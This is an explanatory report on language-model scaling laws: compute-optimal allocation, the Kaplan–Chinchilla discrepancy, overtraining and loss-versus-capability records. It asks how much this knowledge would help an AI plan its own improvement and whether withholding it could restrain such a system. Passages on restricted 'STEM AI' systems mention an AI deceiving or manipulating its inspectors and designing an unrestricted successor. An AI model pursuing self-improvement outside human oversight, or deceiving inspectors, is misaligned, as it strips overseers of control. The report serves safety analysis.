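# How much scaling-law knowledge would help an AI plan its own improvement, and how easily it could be rediscovered

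## What are scaling laws, and why might they matter to an AI that plans its own improvement?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's error from its size, the amount of data it learns from and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers find the formula by training many networks of different sizes, recording the error of each and fitting a curve. For language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the curve is smooth enough that developers use it to predict the error of models they have not yet built. Earlier work had examined how error falls with more data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that error also falls regularly with model size and computation, with some trends holding over more than a ten-million-fold range.

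Developers use these formulas to decide how to spend money on the next model. An AI system that helped develop its own successor could use them in the same way, to work out what it stood to gain. Anyone who hopes to make an AI system safer by limiting what it learns should therefore care whether scaling laws would help it more than any other knowledge, and whether it could work them out without being taught them.

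### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number (N) of adjustable values, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the amount of training data (D) is counted in tokens. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces.

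The usual measure of a model's performance is the pretraining loss, the average error of its next-token predictions on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The error at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero. The loss is the average of these errors over all the tokens in a test text, and some papers call it log-perplexity. Ordinary text often allows several continuations, so even an ideal predictor would have some loss, which researchers call the irreducible loss.

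Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb that C is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take about 33 hours on a machine performing 10^15 operations a second.

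Whoever runs the training must also choose the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments). The basic formulas leave these out, on the assumption that the experimenter chose them well. Some hardly matter within reasonable limits. In the 2020 experiments, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. Others matter a great deal, especially in small models, which makes it harder to find a scaling law with little compute.

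### Why the points fall on a line

Most scaling laws are power laws. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. For models with ample training data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076. That formula gives these values:

| Parameters (N) | log₁₀ N | Loss (L) | log₁₀ L |
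|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | 4.02 | 0.604 |
| 10 million | 7 | 3.37 | 0.528 |
| 100 million | 8 | 2.83 | 0.452 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 2.38 | 0.376 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 1.99 | 0.300 |

From each row to the next, the logarithm of N rises by 1 and the logarithm of L falls by 0.076, so the five points form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The steepness of that line, 0.076, is the scaling exponent. Someone who had trained only the three smallest models could extend the line through their results to predict L for the other two. The last row of the table is also a forecast, because the largest model in the 2020 study had 1.5 billion parameters.

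The returns from adding parameters are small and diminishing. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.65, and the last lowers it by less than 0.4. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. Data behave similarly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the gain from doubling either input at only a few per cent.

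The formula in the table has no term for irreducible loss. A more general version is L = L∞ + A / x^α, where x is parameters, data or compute, α is the scaling exponent, A is a constant and L∞ is the loss that remains at any scale. Only the reducible loss, the part above L∞, makes a straight line on logarithmic axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines scaling laws this way and recommends treating them as local empirical models, because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes. The constants also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens, so a planner cannot simply copy them from one project to another.

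A law in parameters alone also assumes that data are plentiful. A model can be too small to represent everything in its data, or too large for the data to train it fully. Fuller formulas include both model size and the amount of data. The 2020 paper used such a formula to recommend how to balance the two, but later work overturned that recommendation.

### Planning as a question of returns

An AI system planning its own improvement has to choose between more compute, more data, a larger successor and research into better methods, and estimate how much each would help for the resources it requires. Human developers face the same choice before every large training run.

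In the 2020 study, the exponent for compute is 0.050 when each compute budget goes to a model of the best size for it. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by about 3.4 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 per cent. If research produced a training method that reached any given loss with half the compute, the discovery would be worth as much to the next training run as doubling the hardware. A planner that knows the exponent can therefore compare the gains from hardware and research on one scale. The exponent does not give the cost of the research, its odds of success, or how much more a model with 3.4 per cent less loss could do.

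A planner without a scaling law could still train a larger model and measure the improvement, but it would learn the return only after paying for the run, and trial and error at full size is expensive. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that even now, the experiments involved in developing a model cost more than the final training run.

An AI planning its own improvement would have to do the same calculations whether it had acquired that aim during training or been given it as an instruction. People can assign the task, and some are building systems for it. *Recursa* (2026) describes a system meant to improve its own components: the underlying model, a store of instructions and skills, and the software that connects them. So far its developers have shown gains from revising the store, on tasks held back for testing, and they are still working on extending the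 method to the model itself.

Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper, is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems in repeated rounds) without human oversight, because they are still unsure whether their models' aims match their own.

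### Restricted systems

One way to limit what an AI system can do is to limit what it knows. A restricted system is an AI deliberately trained on, or given access to, only some fields of knowledge. The early proposals for such systems were about keeping the system ignorant of people and had little to do with machine learning.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged more work on advanced AI that doesn't model humans. Much of their case is that people could check such a system's work more reliably. They imagine a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city, with people inspecting the designs before anything is built. A design that looks good to the inspectors is fair evidence of a good design if the system knows little about people, but a system that has learned what people approve of may produce a design that suits the inspectors better than the passengers.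 Knowing little about people would also limit the damage from faulty software, they argue, because hiding activity from people or manipulating them is much easier with a good psychological model of them.

The same essay describes the drawbacks of keeping a system ignorant. An ignorant system is harder to use well, and for some tasks a model of people may be the best way to perform well. Ignorance is also hard to guarantee, because even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever devised it.

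Evan Hubinger's 2020 STEM AI proposal turned the idea into a training plan. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools for inspecting its internals to confirm that its reasoning stayed within those subjects. Such a model might still prove theorems or work out how proteins fold, which could be worth a lot of money, without having the detailed picture of people that deception requires. Hubinger noted that a model whose reasoning stayed within the permitted subjects could still create other models whose reasoning might not.

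Machine learning falls into that gap. As a branch of engineering and mathematics, it would be part of a STEM curriculum unless someone took it out. A restricted system that knew the field well might design an unrestricted successor. Without that knowledge, it would first have to reinvent much of the field. Machine-learning knowledge is therefore a natural candidate for withholding, but a system with none of it could hardly help with research into making other AI systems safe. STEM AI was already weak in that area, because Hubinger thought such research requires thinking about humans.

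Anthropic has already restricted help with machine learning, though in a different way. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing specialised chips. Willison (2026), quoting the company, highlighted its reason, which was that recent models can accelerate their own development. The company expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and at first users could not see when they applied. Researchers objected fiercely. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the restriction visible. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes the change. Under the new rule, the company openly passed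 such requests to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that, under the Fable safeguards, Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own frontier research. He was worried about the concentration of power, but his objection also applies to self-improvement, because a restriction on customers does not slow a model that works on its successor inside the laboratory. The safeguards also limited only the help the model gave and left the knowledge in it. Keeping the knowledge out would mean removing it from the pretraining data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes as promising for some harmful capabilities.

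### Two claims and a test of usefulness

Machine learning overlaps with statistics and ordinary programming, so withholding all of it from an AI would make the system much less useful. The system would lose far less usefulness if its developer could find one small piece of knowledge that self-improvement depends on and withhold only that. Scaling laws may be such a piece, but two claims about them need testing.

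The first claim is that scaling laws are the most useful single piece of machine-learning knowledge for a system planning its own improvement. A formula with a few numbers in it lets a planner forecast the result of its largest expense before committing to it. But other knowledge may be just as useful, such as knowledge of algorithmic progress (how quickly research reduces the compute needed for a given performance) or the practical knowledge of how to make a large training run work at all. The small exponents in scaling laws give some support to these alternatives. A planner that knew only how slowly loss falls with scale might conclude that scaling alone wasn't worth the expense, and the case for going ahead would then depend on what research could add.

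The second claim is that a system could recover the laws from small experiments even if it had never encountered them. The 2020 study included models with as few as 768 parameters, and scaling laws originally appealed to researchers because they could study small models and extrapolate to large ones. Later researchers grew doubtful. Lourie and colleagues cite a literature survey that found laws unreliable when fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer. Based on their own experiments, they attribute much of this unreliability to poorly chosen hyperparameters. With thorough tuning, they found a scaling law in models starting at 4 million parameters, each of which trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, although small errors still compound when extrapolating from models of that size.

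In this report, the "most useful" knowledge is the knowledge whose absence would worsen the plan most and be hardest to make up for. The test compares two planners that are alike except that one lacks some piece of knowledge. That planner first does whatever it can to fill the gap by derivation, experiment or inference from what it does know. The test then compares the two plans and considers how much effort filling the gap took. The rule that training takes about 6 × N × D operations does badly on this test. A planner without any such estimate could not draw up a budget, but it could recover the rule by counting multiplications. A record of how fast training methods improved over the past ten years might do better, because it summarises the work of thousands of people and no short experiment would reproduce it.

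The more easily a system can rediscover scaling laws, the less it loses if nobody teaches them to it, and the weaker the case that they are the most useful knowledge it could have. How easily it can rediscover them depends partly on what else it has. Rediscovery is much easier for a planner that may run its own code on one graphics processor than for one that can only answer questions.

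## Which planning decisions does a scaling law settle?

A planner with a fixed compute budget has to decide how large a model to train and how much text to train it on. A formula in parameters alone cannot answer that. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed one with separate terms for parameters and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

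E is the irreducible loss, written L∞ earlier. A/N^α is the loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from training on too little text. The formula and the rule C ≈ 6ND together give an exact solution for the best way to split a compute budget between N and D.

### Deriving the compute-optimal allocation

A budget of C operations allows any N and D whose product is C/6. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a loss that depends only on the size of the model:

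L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the parameter term falls and the data term rises, since a larger model uses up the budget on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest at the size where the two changes cancel. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying by N gives this condition:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Enlarging the model by 1 per cent removes about α per cent of the parameter term, and the matching 1 per cent cut in tokens adds about β per cent to the data term. At the best size the two amounts are equal. Substituting D = C/(6N) again and collecting the powers of N gives N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β, and therefore:

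N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best amount of data grows as C^(α/(α+β)), where C is compute. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so 100 times the compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If β is larger than α, the data term shrinks faster as data grow, so more of any extra compute should go to parameters.

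A forecast of the loss follows. N^(−α) and D^(−β) are both proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the reducible loss is too. The exponent αβ/(α+β) is smaller than either α or β because each increase in compute is split between parameters and data.

### A worked example

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the 2022 study's training runs and found E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, N grows as C^0.5126, D grows as C^0.4874 and G is about 0.1196.

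Take a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount that the AI laboratory DeepMind spent on a 2021 model called Gopher. One sixth of it is 9.6 × 10^22. Raising that to the power 0.5126 and multiplying by G gives about 72 billion parameters. Dividing 9.6 × 10^22 by the number of parameters gives about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 for each parameter. The parameter term is then 0.0806 and the data term 0.0766, for a predicted loss of 1.974. The same steps give the best split for other budgets:

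| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Reducible loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.85 billion | 20 billion | 23 | 0.736 | 2.553 |
| 10^22 | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 20 | 0.324 | 2.141 |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 16 | 0.063 | 1.880 |

Reducible loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.178. Ten times the compute therefore leaves about 66 per cent of the reducible loss (10^(−0.178)), and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute (2^(1/0.178)).

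The exponent of 0.178 is much larger than the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020, but it applies only to the reducible part of the loss. Going from 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP lowers the total loss by 16 per cent, while going from 10^24 to 10^26 lowers it by only 4 per cent. The 2020 formula has no irreducible term, so it predicts a fall of about 21 per cent for each hundredfold increase in compute at any scale. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) showed that the two results are compatible at small scale. They simulated small training runs from the 2022 formula, fitted the simpler 2020 formula to them and got an exponent of about 0.07. A planner working only with small models could easily choose the simpler formula and become too optimistic about large ones.

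Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their trends could not continue forever. At about 10^4 petaflop-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the loss they predicted from compute fell below the loss they predicted from data, so at least one trend had to fail by then. They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away and uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Gopher's training compute came within a factor of two of it the following year.

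### What a planner can decide with the formula

Suppose a planner has 10^24 FLOP and could have 10^25 by waiting. Before either run starts, the formula gives the best model size for each budget, the amount of text to collect, and a forecast of the loss. For 10^24 FLOP, these are 96 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens, and a loss of 1.960. For 10^25 FLOP, they are 312 billion parameters, 5.3 trillion tokens, and a loss of 1.912.

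The planner only needs to get the model size roughly right. At a fixed budget, a model twice or half the best size ends with about 3 per cent more reducible loss, which about 19 per cent more compute would make up. An error of a factor of four is about as bad as losing half the budget. A rough rule such as "20 tokens for each parameter" therefore gives most of the benefit of knowing the best split between model size and training data, as long as the rule stays roughly right at the planner's scale.

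The formula also shows when data will become the limit. A developer with 16 trillion tokens of usable text can follow the best split up to about 10^26 FLOP. After that, extra compute can only go towards a larger model or repeated passes through the same text. At the optimum, the data term makes up about 49 per cent of the reducible loss, and adding parameters doesn't reduce it, so even an infinitely large model trained once on that text would only about halve the reducible loss. A developer can't use the formula to estimate the value of repeated passes, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it only to runs that made less than one full pass through the dataset.

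### What the formula leaves open

The formula does not help a planner choose hyperparameters, a network design or the text to train on. It also does not show whether a fall in loss from 1.960 to 1.912 would make the successor noticeably more capable.

The advice on splitting the budget seems to carry over to new data better than the constants do. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on other data, the best model size grew as C^0.50 for a different collection of web text and as C^0.53 for code. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work that found the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for better text.

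Researchers still disagree about the right form for the formula. *Skaling* (2026) adds an interaction between parameters and data, as in the 2020 paper, to the 2022 formula. The two versions forecast the most distant runs in one dataset about equally well when fitted to the full set of results, but with a reduced set, the 2022 formula's error was about six times as large. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) tests a law with separate terms for batch size and the number of training steps. When that law is simplified to the 2022 form, its best model size matches that of a direct fit only over a fairly narrow range of compute, and the paper warns against relying on it to choose model size.

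Uncertainty also grows the further a scaling law is extrapolated. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP. A planner that aimed for the middle of that range would get the model size wrong by less than a factor of two and, because the optimum is flat, would need only up to about 13 per cent more compute. At 10^26 FLOP, however, 13 per cent is more than twenty times the compute used to train Gopher, so a planner would have good reason to run more experiments first.

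### Two laws, two plans

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. They found that the best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.73, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model more than five times as large but use less than twice as much text.

Developers behaved accordingly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and used the same number of tokens. MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters but used only 270 billion tokens.

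Hoffmann and colleagues revisited the question with more than 400 training runs, on models from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and data in three ways: by finding the best model at each point along the training curves, by comparing models of different sizes at the same compute, and by fitting the loss formula. With all three methods, they found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. By the first method, a model the size of GPT-3 should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

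They then compared the two laws at 10^21 FLOP. The 2020 law gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and theirs gave 2.86 billion, so they trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. In a larger test, they used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a varied test collection. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0.

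The test at 10^21 FLOP is the cleaner evidence, because Chinchilla had other advantages. It was trained with a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), its parameters were stored more precisely, and its training text, which was four times as long, was more likely to include some of the test passages. But the two comparisons agree, and developers came to call the new advice the Chinchilla scaling law.

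### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and the 2020 team had used one long schedule for every run, which suited short runs badly. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the gap. They reproduced the 2020 method and then corrected it in stages, using more than 900 training runs in all. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

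| Stage | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|
| The 2020 method | C^0.84 |
| Count the computation in the output layer | C^0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | C^0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit the length of each run | C^0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | C^0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size.

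The output layer turns the network's internal result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count its computation. That made little difference for a large model, but the layer accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the computation in the smallest models Porian and colleagues tested. During warmup, the opening phase of training, the learning rate rises from near zero. The warmup in the 2020 schedule lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than some small models should have used in their entire training. These models had to train on too much text to get through it, so the best amount of data appeared to grow slowly with compute and the best model size appeared to grow fast. Finally, the large batch size meant that small models updated their parameters only a few hundred times.

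Pearce and Song reached a similar diagnosis mostly by algebra. They focused on the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers and which the 2020 team had not counted. When they removed those parameters from the count in the 2022 formula and limited it to the 2020 study's model sizes, the best size appeared to grow as C^0.74 to C^0.78. They then trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

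Pearce and Song missed the warmup problem, probably because they were trying to explain the adjusted figure of 0.73 rather than the original 0.88. But the two teams agree that the wrong law came from small models and that the errors would have faded at larger scale. The 2020 formula fitted its own data very well. An AI that trained a few small models and found that the results fell close to a straight line could make the same mistakes without any sign of them.

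The 2022 study also contained an error. Its third method, fitting the loss formula, gave constants that implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from the positions and colours of points in a published chart and found two causes. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original team later confirmed, and the team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent. For a trillion-parameter model, a planner using the third method's results would have looked for 94 trillion training tokens, compared with 21 trillion under the first method.

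### What the wrong law cost

The refitted formula gives a rough estimate of how much training compute Gopher wasted by being too large for its data. With 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, its parameter term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132, for a predicted loss of about 2.00. A model of the best size would have reached the same loss with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of what Gopher used. Gopher also needed more compute to run after training, because each token passed through four times as many parameters as in Chinchilla.

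Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that switching from the 2020 law to the 2022 law is equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute, for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of 2023. The two laws recommend similar models at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues studied, but their recommendations differ more as budgets grow, so the gain increases with scale. It stays below tenfold for most budgets in current use.

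The figure of 3.7 assumes that developers followed each law exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues say that it is often unclear what rule developers used. Gopher's developers did not follow the 2020 law exactly. Extending that law from its recommendation at 10^21 FLOP to Gopher's budget gives a model of nearly 500 billion parameters, which is larger than Gopher. The true average may therefore have been lower than 3.7.

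Either estimate limits how much the right split can be worth. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has been growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, even a 3.7-fold loss set developers back by less than a year. A self-improving system would still improve if it used the wrong exponent, though it would waste a lot of money.

### Training past the optimum

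The best split gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which grows with the number of parameters. Developers who expect heavy use now routinely train a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, a practice called over-training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists several examples, including Meta's Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Google's Gemma 7B, trained on 6 trillion (about 860 per parameter). Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

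The loss formula can show when training a smaller model on more data saves compute overall. At 1,900 tokens per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. With the refitted constants, the formula predicts that a compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with 34 billion parameters and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model therefore takes between five and six times as much compute to train, but it uses about 52 billion fewer FLOP for each token it processes in use. After about 12 trillion tokens, this saving equals the extra training compute. These numbers are only illustrative, because Meta's data and methods differ from those behind the constants.

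The calculation also depends on the formula holding far from the compute-optimal point. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On a logarithmic chart of reducible loss against compute, the line for 640 tokens per parameter was higher than the line for 20 but had nearly the same slope. A formula fitted to small runs accurately predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as all the runs used for the fit. The paper tested ratios only up to 640 tokens per parameter, a third of the ratio for Llama 3 8B.

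Developers can therefore use scaling laws without following the split between model size and training data that the laws recommend. *InfoLaw* (2026), for example, measures how far a small trial model is from the Chinchilla optimum, then chooses the amount of data that puts the full-sized model equally far from it. The forecast uses the Chinchilla law as a reference point, but the developer chooses how much to over-train for other reasons.

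The newest of these reasons is repeated sampling, in which a model attempts the same problem many times, because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* finds that over-training is the better choice when training and use share one compute budget. An AI that intended to run many copies of its successor, each making many attempts at research problems, would have the same reason to make the successor small. To decide how small, it would need to estimate how much work the copies would do, which the loss formula does not include.

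## Can a scaling law tell a system how capable its successor would be?

A scaling law predicts only a model's loss, which is its average error on unseen text. To plan its successor, a system would also need to predict from that loss what the successor could do. Such predictions are fairly accurate for averages over many tasks when the training data stay the same. They are poor for individual abilities, and they leave out most of what later training adds.

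### Why lower loss usually means more ability

Much text records the results of thinking, so a model often has to reproduce some of that thinking to predict the text. For example, it can't reliably predict the last line of a calculation without working out the answer. Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same skill, because a model that finds the regularities in a text can also store that text in less space.

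Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models trained on text from the same source performed alike on tests of ability when their loss was equal, so a small model trained for a long time could match a large one trained briefly. This is compatible with the finding of Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, that the training data largely determine how loss on one text translates into loss on other texts and tests, while model size and network design have little effect.

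A planner could use this by training a few small models on the successor's data and plotting their test scores against their loss. It would then forecast the successor's loss with the scaling law and use the plot to convert that loss into a score. In 2024, Gadre and colleagues fitted a similar curve relating loss to the average error on a set of tests, and used it to predict the average error of a model that took 20 times as much compute as their experiments. If the planner changed the mixture of training text, it would have to draw the plot again.

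### Why single abilities are harder to forecast

Averaging scores across tasks hides how much the tasks differ. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found a simple, predictable trend on only 39 per cent of tasks. On the rest, scores were too noisy to extrapolate, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or fell as models grew.

The way researchers mark tests explains part of this. On a multiple-choice question, a model scores a point if it gives the right answer a higher probability than any other answer. Suppose a model fails because it gives the right answer 30 per cent and a wrong answer 35 per cent. A larger model might raise the right answer to 36 per cent. It would pass if the wrong answer fell to 34 per cent, but fail if the wrong answer rose to 38 per cent. A forecast of the right answer's probability therefore isn't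 enough to predict whether the larger model will pass.

Thresholds are a worse problem. Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain level, and then improve. If all of a planner's small models have losses above that level, they will all score near chance, and the planner can't use those scores to predict what a larger model could do.

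### OpenAI's record

Until recently, almost all public evidence on loss and ability came from models far smaller than the best commercial ones. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of its models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the record covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's reply.

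| OpenAI model | Loss | Equally likely choices | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | |

The third column is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number.

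According to overfeed.news, Pachocki said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and to expect further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The objection is serious for a planner. Pachocki could match 0.76 to new mathematics because he had seen the model do it. His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70, at least as overfeed.news reports it, doesn't name a specific ability, so it would be hard to prove wrong. A scaling law might let a system predict that its successor would reach 0.70, and the system could reasonably expect the successor to be better overall, but it still wouldn't know whether the successor could, for instance, design a better training method.

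The record shows loss by date and leaves out training compute, so it is also not a scaling law. Raschka welcomed the publication but wanted to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. He also pointed out that loss does not measure success at tasks, though he found it fascinating how well loss still tracks apparent real-world performance.

There are doubts about the measurements too. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. This would matter because the average error per token depends on the number of tokens. If a passage has 100 tokens and the average error is 0.90, the total error is 90. If a new model splits the same passage into 90 longer tokens and has the same total error, its average is 1.00, so it looks worse without predicting the passage any worse. Mowshowitz also says the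 philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI acknowledges having little unseen text to test on.

### What reinforcement learning adds

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Pretraining loss also does not measure a model's ability to solve a hard problem by writing out thousands of tokens of working, since the model must predict each token immediately.

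GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse, so a planner that ranked those two models by loss would put them in the wrong order.

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Kaplan published the company's loss record in December 2026, and 机器之心 gives the following figures:

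| Anthropic model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
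| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313. Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's because each company uses its own data and units. Readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The capability scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

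Among the seven models from 2026 in this table, scores closely follow loss. A straight line through them rises about 0.56 points for each 0.001 fall in loss, and every model is within 2.6 points of it. But the line gives a score of about 155 at a loss of 0.279, while the three Sonnet models scored between 130 and 140.5. Reinforcement learning improved along with pretraining over this period, so the line reflects both. A system that used it to forecast a successor would be assuming, perhaps without knowing it, that both would keep improving together.

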